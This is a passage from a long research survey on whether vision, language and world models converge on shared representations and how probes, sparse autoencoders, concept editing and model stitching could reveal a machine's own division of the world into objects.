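Two models may agree on an item's nearest neighbours only because the dataset contains few similar items. If a set of 1,024 Wikipedia images has only one mug, for example, both models could match it with other tableware, even if they would disagree about which mugs are most alike. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by adding more items. With 1,024 items, a vision model and a language model shared an average of 13.5% of each item's 10 nearest neighbours. With 15 million, they shared 0.8%. The proportion of items for which both models had the same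 single nearest neighbour fell from 5.8% to 0.1%.

Chance cannot explain the fall, since correcting for it changes the scores by less than 0.01. The largest set came from a different collection of web images, but the overlap also dropped sharply with a million items from Wikipedia alone. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of between 0.35 and 0.62 in a large set. Koepke and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a car. Both kinds of model find reasonable matches in a large collection, but the vision model picks another car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same model of car in any pose.

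When Koepke's team kept k at 1 per cent of the collection as it grew, the overlap stayed steady. They use this to reinterpret Gröger's result. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so the "local" neighbourhoods that survived calibration were broad categories. In a collection of 15 million, a neighbourhood of that relative size contains 150,000 items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the local agreement Gröger's team kept and the global agreement it rejected both reflect the same coarse overlap. It may be more accurate to say that the teams asked different questions, since Gröger's was mainly whether similarity increases with capability and Koepke's was how fine-grained it is.

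A further experiment used photographs from 1,000 labelled classes, with computer-written captions of up to 500 words. In a representational similarity analysis of all the photographs, the correlation between image and text models was only 51 to 58 per cent as high as that between pairs of vision models. Longer captions helped, but only up to between 100 and 250 words, so missing description was not the only obstacle. Keeping only the three main directions in which the representations varied raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.75, which again suggests that the models share the broad layout.

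Other figures from the experiment fit this account less neatly. For the averages of whole classes, the correlation between image and text models was 0.79, about 84 per cent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Within single classes, image and text models still reached 77 to 85 per cent of the level for vision models, so on this measure similarity doesn't decline steadily from coarse to fine. But *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) also found that images and text agree more on how groups of items relate to one another than on the arrangement within each group.

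Image and text models appear to separate broad kinds of thing in similar ways but to differ in detail. Both would group mugs with tableware rather than vehicles. Among thousands of mugs, the image model might group those seen from the same angle, and the text model those with the same kind of slogan. A model could also lack a concept without either score revealing it.

### Do better models still become more alike?

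Koepke and colleagues also tested the original prediction on 55 language models, including recent ones. The newer models did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning but were not correspondingly more similar to vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and similarity to a vision model was 0.46 with short, noisy captions from Wikipedia and 0.66 with detailed descriptions written by people. Cutting those descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so caption quality seems to matter more than length.

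With good descriptions, the overlap between separately trained image and text models exceeded 0.3. This was higher than for CLIP, a system whose image and text parts were trained together, but well below the 0.5 or so for two models of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues give good reason to think that better language models still become more similar to vision models in the coarse sense. But because they used only 1,024 items at a time, they don't answer the objection that fine-grained similarity disappears in a large collection.

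### Untrained networks look alike too

If networks become similar by learning about the same world, they should be less similar before training. In May 2026, Usama and Chang reported the opposite for language models in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 models and compared the internal states of each pair. The average similarity (measured by CKA) was 0.864 for randomly initialised, untrained versions of the models and 0.612 for the trained ones. Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity comes from the networks' common design, and that training makes them less similar.

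The CKA figures need caution because the researchers did not apply null calibration, and 800 items is few for networks this wide. They also report elsewhere a CKA of 0.83 to 0.90 for trained models on the same problems, and do not explain why the figure here is so much lower. Their neighbour overlap is better evidence because width does not inflate it, and it is also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). One likely reason is that even an untrained network gives similar internal states to texts that share many words, so any two untrained networks will group the same texts together.

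That explanation can't apply to an image model and a text model, which receive nothing in common before training. The finding is therefore mainly a reason not to treat similarity between two language models as a sign that they have learned about the same world. It also shows that a high similarity score need not reflect any concepts.

### What similar geometry leaves open

Even a perfect score would not show what the two models represent. Landau and Keren (2026) make this objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a system sees a mug, and also when it sees a teacup in poor light. The state might represent mugs, in which case the system is mistaken about the teacup, or it might represent mugs-or-dimly-lit-teacups, in which case the system is right both times. A record of what activates the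 state fits both descriptions. Finding a second system with a state that has exactly the same pattern of activity would not show which description is correct.

One response in philosophy ties what a state represents to its function, or how it helps the system succeed. Early versions required the function to come from evolution, which would exclude neural networks. Nicholas Shea allows functions that come from learning, so states in a trained network could have them. Landau and Keren therefore recommend that researchers find out what a representation does inside a network, and which other parts of the network use it, before deciding what it represents.

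The objection is a version of Quine's point that the same observations can support several translations, so it concerns the most extreme grade of difference. It is strongest against the claim that networks are discovering reality itself. Landau and Keren accept that the hypothesis can also be read more modestly, as the claim that networks converge on a statistical model of their data, and the objection is weaker against that reading.

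### The case for a shared structure

Some defenders of the hypothesis have tried to identify what the models have in common. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that it is the pattern of which objects have which attributes. In their account, each attribute corresponds to a direction in a model's space of internal states, and the state for an object is approximately a weighted sum:

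state for a mug ≈ w₁ × (holds drinks) + w₂ × (has a handle) + w₃ × (ceramic) + noise.

The attributes are the same for every model, but the directions, weights and noise vary. Two objects with many attributes in common will be close together in any good model, so an object should have the same neighbours in each. The distances may differ, because a vision model might give more weight to the handle and a language model to the drinks. This would explain why Gröger's team found shared neighbours without shared distances.

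Bangachev and colleagues tested this idea by using sparse autoencoders to extract features from the internal states of image, text and combined models. If the shared structure consists of attributes, these features should match across models better than the original states do. They usually did when measured by neighbour overlap, especially between image and text models. Language models and specialised text models also agreed more about common words than rare ones, as expected if scarce data adds noise. But the researchers compared each item's 10 nearest neighbours in samples of 1,000 items, so their evidence is as coarse as Huh's. They also tested no model with more than 4 billion parameters.

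In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) come closer to what Landau and Keren ask for, because they test what internal states do. For each word, they found the direction in a model's internal states that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then used some of the words to fit a single rotation from one model's directions to another's, and tested it on other words. In one test, they took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in a language model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to the internal states for half of an image in a model that describes pictures. The picture showed two dogs, but the model now reported an elephant in the altered half. Over 24 pairs of objects and four language models, such changes worked 92 per cent of the time.

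The model that described the pictures had learned from images paired with text, which could explain the match. Murphy and Brostow repeated the test with 19 image classifiers trained without text, on photographs sorted into 1,000 numbered classes. A rotated direction from a language model raised the odds of the intended class about twentyfold relative to the others. On a logarithmic scale, this effect was only 23 per cent as large as that of the classifier's own direction. About two-thirds of it also went to closely related classes, so much of what transferred was again the broad category. These results are evidence that a workable translation exists between image and text models, at least for familiar kinds of object.

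However, people had chosen the 1,000 classes, so the classifiers learned which photographs people put together, even though they never saw the class names. When the researchers tested vision models trained without any labels, the internal states still resembled those of language models, but the researchers found no such match in how those states affect outputs. The shared structure may therefore depend partly on human categories.

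Balestriero and LeCun (2026) strengthened the theory in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. They proved that two separately trained models will learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if the two kinds of data are renderings of one world and the pairs of examples that each model learns to treat as related correspond to the same pairs of states of that world. With this in mind, they trained a text model with 109 million parameters on the texts of 940 million images from the web. It scored 0.184 for similarity to vision models, while a language model with 72 billion parameters scored 0.154. What a model learns from can evidently matter more than its size.

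### Photographs that people took and described

All of these experiments compare models trained on records of the world that people made. Someone who photographs a mug has decided that it is worth photographing, chosen where to stand, and usually put it upright near the middle of the frame. Ordinary cameras record three bands of colour because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor. The caption mentions the mug and any slogan on it, but probably not the temperature of the handle or the draught under the table. If an image model and a text model both represent mugs as similar to teacups, they may have learned this from the world, or from people's habit of putting the two in the same pictures and sentences.

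The experiments also provide very little evidence about what models treat as an object, though they provide some about how models classify scenes. Each item is a photograph with its caption, and the scores compare whole items. A vision model could therefore get a high score without tracking the mug as one lasting thing.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They note that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, which could make models converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also say that robotics has not yet shown the same convergence, partly because slow, expensive hardware restricts the amount and variety of data.

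Poor agreement between image and text models is also a poor guide to machines with other bodies. Koepke and colleagues describe the two kinds of model as having different Umwelten (perceptual worlds), like von Uexküll's animals, but text is hardly a sense. A robot with sonar and a robot with a camera, moving around the same kitchen, might well have more in common than a vision model and a language model do, since both robots could detect where a mug is and whether it moves when pushed. To find out, researchers would need to compare systems that gather their own observations, such as world models that learn to predict the effects of their own actions.

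## What objects do systems find by watching and acting?

Systems that learn from unlabelled images, video or their own movements inherit fewer human categories than those trained on captions or labels, so they are better evidence of where a non-human learner would draw the boundaries between objects. So far, the objects they find resemble human ones unevenly. Image networks group the nearby parts of a thing well, but video models often lose track of a thing soon after something hides it. Researchers have hardly begun to vary a learner's body while keeping everything else the same.

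### Which patches belong together?

A vision transformer, a common type of image network, cuts a picture into small square patches and forms an internal state for each one. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, asked whether such networks record which patches belong to the same object. They trained a probe that takes the states x and y of two patches and calculates, in essence,

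probability of same object = σ(xᵀWy + b).

Training sets the matrix W and the number b, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

For one version of DINOv2, a network that learned from unlabelled photographs, the probe classified 90.2 per cent of patch pairs correctly. Always answering "different" would have scored 72.6 per cent, because most pairs come from different objects. The probe scored 82.9 per cent for CLIP, which learned from captioned images, but only 76.3 per cent for MAE, which learned by filling in missing pixels. All three are vision transformers, so the training task seems to matter. DINOv2 learns to represent different views of the same picture consistently, which rewards it for encoding what the views share. It also seems to use the information the probe detects, because it did worse at its own training task when the team shuffled that information among the patches.

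However, the probe learned from outlines that people had drawn. Its success shows that the human division of a scene can be recovered from the network's states, but other divisions might be recoverable equally well. For example, a probe trained on outlines that treat a mug and its saucer as one object might also have succeeded.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the signal weakens with distance. For two patches of one object that are d patches apart, the probe's probability that they belong together roughly follows

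P = a × e^(−d/λ) + c.

In one set of everyday photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43, so the part that depends on distance halved about every four patches. The probe recognised 97.5 per cent of pairs from the smallest objects as belonging together, but only 61.6 per cent of pairs from the largest. It was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. Such a network may represent a long table as several loosely connected regions, and may partly merge two mugs that are side by side.

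Singal also reports that the probe groups a part such as a handle with its mug as readily as it groups two patches within the mug. This seems to match how people count objects, but the probe may have learned it from its training outlines, which presumably included the handle.

### Sorting by look or by kind

Networks also differ from people in what makes two objects seem alike. In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) ran the odd-one-out task on VGG-16, an older image network, with 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. They summarised 20 million of the network's choices in 70 dimensions and the human choices in 68. Two raters then judged what the highest-scoring pictures on each dimension had in common.

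Most of the human dimensions were semantic: they depended on knowledge about the objects, such as whether they are food. A larger share of the network's dimensions were visual, such as "round", "green" or "stringy", or mixed visual and semantic properties. Four other networks showed the same bias. VGG-16 had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 human categories, so training on human labels evidently doesn't guarantee a human mix of properties. The study can't show where the difference comes from, because the human participants had handled many of these objects and talked about them all their lives, while the network had only pictures and labels.

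### Do video models expect hidden things to persist?

Researchers can use video, but not a single photograph, to test whether a network predicts that objects will persist. Meta's V-JEPA models have an encoder, which turns video into representations, and a predictor. During training, the predictor learns to predict the encoder's representations of masked parts of a video from the parts that remain. Researchers then test the model much as psychologists test infants. They show it two closely matched videos, one of which contains an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and take the size of its prediction error as a measure of surprise.

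In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-made scenes that pairs possible videos with impossible ones. V-JEPA's error was larger for the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs, while untrained copies of the model scored close to chance, which is 50 per cent. On two other sets of videos, V-JEPA scored 66 and 62 per cent. A version trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70 per cent on each IntPhys property. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a general learner can acquire such expectations without the inborn knowledge that Spelke attributes to infants. But in a breakdown by property, V-JEPA was not reliably better than untrained networks at detecting violations of solidity or impossible collisions, both of which involve two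 objects interacting.

The success did not carry over to more realistic scenes. For *IntPhys 2* (2025), Bordes, Garrido and colleagues made videos with detailed lighting, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are hidden. People judged 96.4 per cent of them correctly, while the best model, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5 per cent. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) asked whether the models had watched the wrong videos, and trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of recordings from head cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50 per cent. However, 472 hours is only about forty twelve-hour days, much less than a child sees. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) used probes instead of prediction errors and included models that generate video, but every model was still only about 55 to 68 per cent accurate.

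### What the prediction error measures

A large prediction error may have little to do with physics. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on videos of a sphere falling toward either a platform or an opening.

| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Platform beneath | Possible | Impossible |
| Opening beneath | Impossible | Possible |

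The model's average error was larger when the sphere stopped, whatever was beneath it. The model would therefore have seemed to understand support if tested only with openings, but not if tested only with platforms. A single error threshold, chosen in advance to separate possible from impossible videos, correctly classified 80.7 per cent of the videos with openings but only 27.1 per cent of those with platforms.

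The error can also come from the wrong part of the video. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, compared the error over the whole video with the error at the place and time of the impossible event. Early in the training of a model on video from infants' head cameras, the two measures gave different results on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, the error over the whole video gave the right answer even though the error at the event gave the wrong one. By the end of training, the two measures agreed on about 89 per cent of pairs.

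Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, instead examined what V-JEPA 2 predicts for a hidden region. They hid a moving ball and compared the predictor's output for that region with the encoder's representations of two scenes, one with the ball still there and one with it gone. Just after the ball was hidden, the prediction of a middle-sized version of the model was closer to the scene with the ball in 92 per cent of cases. About a quarter of a second later, the figure was zero. When a box closed over the ball and carried it along, the model predicted that the ball was inside in at most 5 per cent of cases.

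Yet the encoder still had the information. For three and a half seconds, a probe of its states identified what was in the closed box with 91 to 100 per cent accuracy, but only a weak trace of the ball reached the predictor's output. In that output, the ball hardly counts as an object once it is out of sight, and is more like one of Hirsch's outcars.

Learning by prediction doesn't have to produce this failure. When the team also hid 90 per cent of the rest of the scene, as in the model's original training, the same version continued to predict the ball for 1.1 seconds. After further training on ordinary video, a smaller version did so for between 1.1 and 1.6 seconds. After 3,000 training steps on artificial scenes with boxes, the middle-sized model predicted that the ball would be in the box every time. Its IntPhys score rose from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent, but similar training without boxes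 raised the score just as much and did not lead the model to predict a ball inside a box. A high IntPhys score is therefore weak evidence that a model predicts that hidden things persist.

Models that generate video can draw convincing objects without tracking their positions precisely. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 of them pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes, such as a box resting a few millimetres short of or past the point where it would fall off a table. The best model showed the right outcome for both pictures in only 18.3 per cent of pairs. Random guessing would have scored 25 per cent, and always showing the same outcome would have scored zero. When told what would happen, the same model drew both outcomes correctly in 73.7 per cent of pairs, so drawing was not its main difficulty. On the same test, a vision-language model, which had learned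 from human language and answered in words, was much better than the video models at changing its prediction only when the outcome changed.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, describe video generators that let objects vanish behind screens or pass through solid barriers. They trained a model on artificial scenes designed to correct this, and human judges ranked it third of 14 models. But the judges chose which of two videos they preferred, so the ranking doesn't show how often each model kept track of a hidden object.

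### Whatever moves together when pushed

We can also define an object by how it moves when pushed. Under Spelke's principle of cohesion, an object's parts move together, so a learner could find a mug's boundary by pushing one point and seeing what else moves. This definition doesn't refer to cups, drinking or any other human category.

*Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025) describes SpelkeNet, a network that learned to predict how the parts of a scene might move, and uses it to find things in still pictures that would move together. The network first estimates which regions would probably move if poked. The researchers then apply many "virtual pokes" to such a region, each specifying a movement at one point, and the network predicts how the rest of the scene would move. Points that consistently move with the poked point form a segment. On a set of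 pictures in which people had marked the things that would move together, SpelkeNet found the segments more accurately than Segment Anything, a program that had learned from pictures already divided into segments.

A learner's body could affect which objects it finds. Suppose a mug stands on a saucer, and we push the mug 10 pixels left, then 10 pixels right, then lift it 10 pixels. For each movement, we divide the distance another point moves in the same direction by 10, then average the three fractions.

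| Point | Left | Right | Up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Saucer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a point has to score at least 0.6 to belong to the mug, the handle belongs and the saucer doesn't. But a wheeled robot that can only push sideways would give the saucer an average score of 0.8 and count the mug and saucer as one object. A machine too weak to move the table can't discover by pushing that the table is separate from the floor. Defining objects by pushing avoids human categories, but which objects a system finds still depends on which pushes its body can make.

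SpelkeNet never physically pushes anything, so its virtual pokes can reveal only what it has learned from watching. It would presumably predict that a mug glued to its saucer would separate from it when pushed.

Some world models learn from actions. Hristov and colleagues found that three such models made larger errors when given the wrong action, as they should, but also when colours changed. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) trained a world model to compare the results of two actions from the same starting point. The researchers then either moved an object instantly to another place, which no action could do, or recoloured part of the scene. In a simulation of two rooms, the impossible move produced 7.5 times as much surprise as the new colour, compared with 1.3 times for an earlier model. The advantage was smaller in two other tasks. Comparing actions seems to help a model distinguish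 what an action can change from what only looks different.

### Does moving teach more than watching?

Both Garrido's and Su's teams suggest that a learner may need to act to understand how objects interact. *Learning sparse and meaningful representations through embodiment* (Clay and colleagues, 2021) is an early comparison of learning with and without acting. An agent explored a simulated three-dimensional building and was rarely rewarded. Without labels, it formed stable representations of things such as doors, with only a few of its units active at a time. The researchers judged these representations better in some respects than those of networks that had learned from images without acting.

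However, the agent had a goal as well as the ability to move. Doors led towards rewards, so representing them would have helped it even if movement itself taught it nothing. Its movements also determined what it saw, so a cleaner experiment would give an active and a passive learner the same images. Richard Held and Alan Hein did something close to this with pairs of kittens in 1963. One kitten walked around a small carousel and pulled the other, which sat in a basket and received similar visual experience. Only the kittens that walked developed normal visual control of their movements, such as stretching out a paw when approaching a surface. This shows that self-produced movement matters for using vision to guide action, but the experiment did not test which things the kittens took to be objects.

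### Newborn chicks and networks with the same view

A difference between an animal and a network may only reflect what each has seen. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, largely removed this difference in experience. They raised newborn chicks in chambers where the only object was one shown on a screen. They then built a virtual copy of the chambers, recorded what an agent would see while moving through it, and trained vision transformers on those images. Both the chicks and the networks learned to recognise the object from new angles. A general learner appears to need no more than a chick's visual experience to acquire this ability.

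Chicks seem to hatch expecting hidden objects to stay where they went, and experience does not easily overturn this expectation. In *Object Permanence in Newborn Chicks is Robust Against Opposing Evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues raised chicks in a virtual world where objects jumped to a new place while out of view. The chicks saw thousands of these events and no normal ones, but they still searched as if hidden objects stayed where they had gone. V-JEPA 2, by contrast, changed its expectations about boxes after 3,000 training steps. A network's expectations seem to follow its training, so one trained on objects that jump while hidden might well learn to expect this.

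### The same task through different encoders

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (August 2026), Li, Ma and colleagues examined whether learning to predict the effects of actions makes world models converge. They combined several ready-made image encoders with predictors of the same design. Each predictor learned to predict the next observation from earlier ones and the agent's actions, in five simulated tasks including steering through a maze, pushing a block and moving a rope.

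Three of the encoder types were transformers: DINOv2, MAE and SigLIP (which learned from both images and text). The fourth, ResNet, was a convolutional network, an older design that processes images with small local filters. The researchers measured nearest-neighbour overlap between each predictor and a reference predictor built on a small DINOv2 encoder. In most tasks, the predictors built on MAE and SigLIP grew more similar to the reference over ten rounds of training, while the one built on ResNet stayed near its low starting point. Similarity was usually lower in the predictors than in the encoders at first and often rose again with training, so the predictors did not simply copy the similarities between their encoders. In longer runs, similarity did not keep rising steadily.

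The ResNet version's convolutional design probably contributed to its lack of convergence. Poor learning is another possible explanation, since it succeeded in only 26 per cent of block-pushing trials, compared with 90 per cent for the reference. But it solved the maze 76 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the larger DINOv2 versions, and its similarity score was still the lowest.

The team also joined the first half of one transformer-based predictor to the second half of another, with a small trained network to translate between them. These combinations solved the maze in 72 to 90 per cent of trials. In a task that required getting past a wall, they succeeded in zero to 64 per cent of trials, and the two that began with the MAE predictor almost always failed. The predictors must share some usable information, though the amount depends on the task. The team did not try this with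 ResNet, so we can't conclude from its different arrangement that translation is impossible.

All of these models controlled the same simulated bodies and received the same camera images, so the study isolates the effect of the visual encoder. It therefore gives no evidence about whether a system with wheels would find different objects than one with hands.

### Changing the body

Robotics projects vary the body mostly to find out whether one robot can benefit from another's experience. *Open X-Embodiment* (Open X-Embodiment Collaboration, 2023) describes shared models trained on recordings from 22 different robots. Several robots became more capable because the models had also learned from other robots. So at least part of what a network learns about handling objects is useful to more than one body. But most of the recordings came from robot arms, which differ from one another much less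 than an arm differs from a wheeled base.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025) compared more distant bodies, those of humans and robots, in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*. It trained models to produce movements from camera images and written instructions, and added videos of people doing tasks by hand to the training data. The videos helped the robots only if the model had already learned from a wide enough range of scenes, tasks and robots. With enough variety, the videos nearly doubled performance in situations that only they covered, and the model's internal states for human and robot recordings became more alike. This experiment comes closest to isolating variety of experience, including variety of bodies, as a cause of shared representations.

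In both projects, however, the bodies share a single network, and training rewards it for reusing whatever the bodies have in common. People also chose the tasks and described them in words. Two robots that learned separately, in the same kitchen and with the same goals, could still divide it into different objects. They would most likely differ on things like the mug and saucer, which one robot can pull apart and the other can only push around together.

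## Which tests would reveal a different ontology?

In the earlier example, one robot can lift a mug off its saucer and the other can only push the two around together. A test should show whether the pushing robot represents them as one object while the gripping robot represents them as two. Tests differ mainly in how many other explanations a positive result leaves open. The weakest rely on what a system says, while stronger ones look at what it does when researchers change its internal states or give it something new to learn.

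### Asking the system

We can ask a robot that can talk how many things are in front of it, but its answer can come from human text. A robot that has learned from text will presumably say that a mug and a saucer are two things, even if the part of it that plans movements has never treated them as separate objects.

A model can also have read about a concept without applying it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet orbiting its sun. For ten of those positions, the prompt also gave the strength of the gravitational force on the planet, without saying what the number measured, and the models had to predict it for the rest. The models had learned from large amounts of text about physics and could presumably have stated Newton's law of gravitation, but most of their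 predictions were poor. Newer models may well do better, but we couldn't find out by asking them to state the law.

### Probes

A probe uses a system's internal states, so it doesn't depend on what the system says. To test the pushing robot, researchers could train a probe to judge whether two patches of an image belong to the same object, using outlines that separate mugs from saucers. If the probe succeeds, the robot's internal states contain enough information to tell a mug from its saucer. This is a modest result, because the camera image contains that information too.

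A powerful probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. Researchers train the same kind of probe on labels assigned at random, which it can only memorise, and calculate

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

If a probe scores 90 per cent on the real labels and 85 per cent on the random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and memorising could account for most of its success. Hewitt and Liang found that, for identifying parts of speech, simple probes were more selective than complex ones of similar accuracy.

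Even a selective probe may detect something the system never uses. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a model answered wrongly. A probe of the model's final layer still identified the right answer 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a probe may respond to something that merely correlates with the property of interest, as a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech.

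The most serious limitation of probing for our purposes is that researchers must first choose which property to look for. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a procedure in which they start with hypotheses about what a model might encode and then try to extract it. If the pushing robot groups things by whether they slide together, a probe for mugs will not reveal this, and may even lead researchers to think that the robot has the human category.

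### Letting the categories emerge

An early attempt to avoid choosing the categories in advance was latent subclass learning. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, trained a classifier on the internal states of language models to answer a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase is a named entity, a group that includes people, places, dates and numbers. The classifier had to reach its answer through 32 unnamed classes. If sᵢ is a phrase's score for class i, then

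probability of "yes" = σ(log Σ e^(sᵢ)),

so a high score for any one class is enough. Training encouraged the classifier to use many classes and to put each phrase firmly in one of them, but nobody specified what the classes should be.

Some of the classes were familiar. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the classes from ELMo, a language model from 2018, matched the human category of people at 0.81 and dates at 0.38. The classes from BERT matched people at only 0.48 but dates at 0.70, and tended to group people with countries and nationalities. The human labels also separate counting numbers from ordinals such as "third". Both models instead grouped numbers up to about seven with the ordinals and separated them from larger numbers. A probe trained on the human labels would have missed this difference in boundaries.

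The classifier had to form each category itself, so a match with a human one is good evidence that the category is prominent in the model's states. Michael and colleagues warn that failing to find a category is not good evidence that it is absent, since the method can easily miss structure. People also still choose the opening question, and the pressure to use many classes could produce divisions that the model never relies on.

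Sparse autoencoders do not need even a yes-or-no question. An autoencoder turns each internal state into a long list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the state from the list. Training minimises

error in the rebuilt state + λ × penalty for active features,

where λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. Researchers then look at which inputs activate each feature and try to describe what they have in common.

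Two studies from 2025 give reasons to doubt that these features are a model's real concepts. If they were, we could list each robot's features and compare them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) showed that the features an autoencoder finds depend on how many it is allowed. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small autoencoder might learn six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can learn nine, one for each combination, so that only "blue square" is active. The penalty on active features favours the larger list, although it contains no new information. When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features of a first, it broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger autoencoders also found features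 that smaller ones lacked, so neither size gave a complete list of basic units.

The second study changed only the random starting values for training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched the features of autoencoders trained on the same model and the same data. Two autoencoders for a small language model shared 42 per cent of their features, and two for the much larger Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent. Across nine autoencoders for the small model, about 35 per cent of features appeared in just one. Some of these had clear meanings, so we can't dismiss them all as noise. Agreement was higher with smaller autoencoders, longer training and an older design.

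If autoencoders for our two robots shared 30 per cent of their features, we therefore couldn't conclude that the robots had different ontologies. Researchers would have to train several autoencoders on each robot and check whether the features differed more between robots than between autoencoders trained on the same robot. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only rebuilds internal states can reliably separate them without extra assumptions. So an autoencoder trained on a robot that has always seen mugs on saucers might find a single feature for the pair, even if the robot has one for each.

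### Changing a concept and watching what happens

Researchers can test whether a system uses a concept by altering the internal state that seems to represent it and checking whether behaviour changes as expected. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) did this for nested categories in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They looked for a direction in a model's internal states for each broader category, such as "part of France". Then they gave the model the words "Paris is part of", subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and checked whether the model now assigned Germany a higher probability than France.

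Their results show that a probe can be badly misleading. For living things, they could read the right broader category from Llama 3.1 8B 75 per cent of the time, and edits changed its predictions as intended 53 per cent of the time. For Qwen3 14B, reading succeeded slightly more often, at 80 per cent, but edits worked only 12 per cent of the time. Reading alone would have made the two models look much alike. Random changes of the same size almost never worked in Llama 3.1 8B, so the successful edits there depended on the direction of the change and not just on disturbing the model.

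A concept should also have consequences beyond the answer that researchers edit. If they edit a model so that it places Tokyo in Turkey instead of Japan, the model should also change the city's region from Eastern to Western Asia, but keep its continent the same. Sakata and colleagues found that edits sometimes had such consistent effects, though this varied by model and subject. For the pushing robot, we could alter only the state that represents the mug's position. If the robot then predicts a new position for the saucer too, a single state probably represents both.

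An edit can mislead if it damages the system. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) removed features from a model that was judging statements true or false, and guarded against this problem by checking that the model still gave one of those two answers. Of the 100 features that a truth probe weighted most heavily, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features that were important by both measures reversed 13 per cent of the answers. Removing 16 that were important only to the probe reversed 6 per cent, and removing random features reversed 1 per cent. The study covers one model and one task, but it shows that even a probe for something the model uses can depend mostly on features that have little effect on its answers.

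A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one because the system may store the same information in a second place, or in a form that no single direction captures. Qwen3 14B may therefore use its categories of living things in some way that Sakata's method did not affect.

### Joining two networks

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations. Li, Ma and colleagues used it when they joined halves of different world models. Leask and colleagues explain that a small loss of performance suggests that the two networks represent things similarly. If the gripping robot's later layers can plan from the pushing robot's early layers, those early layers must contain the information the task requires.

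The small trained connection that translates between the two halves is the weak point. Like a powerful probe, a powerful connection could learn part of the task itself, so researchers should keep it simple and check how well it works with an untrained first half. The choice of task matters just as much, because a combined network could find its way around the table without separating mugs from saucers. Success would not show that the two robots distinguish them in the same way. Researchers would need a task that depends on the distinction, such as predicting what happens when somebody else lifts the mug. Failure, as with edits, could just mean that the connection was too simple or had too little training.

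### What a system learns next

Two systems that behave alike on familiar tasks may still differ in what they learn from a few new examples. Vafa and colleagues based a test on this. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of ten million simulated solar systems, until its predictions of where planets would go next were almost perfect. Kepler could also predict orbits, from the observation that they are ellipses. Newton explained them by a force that depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance r between them:

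F ∝ m₁m₂ / r².

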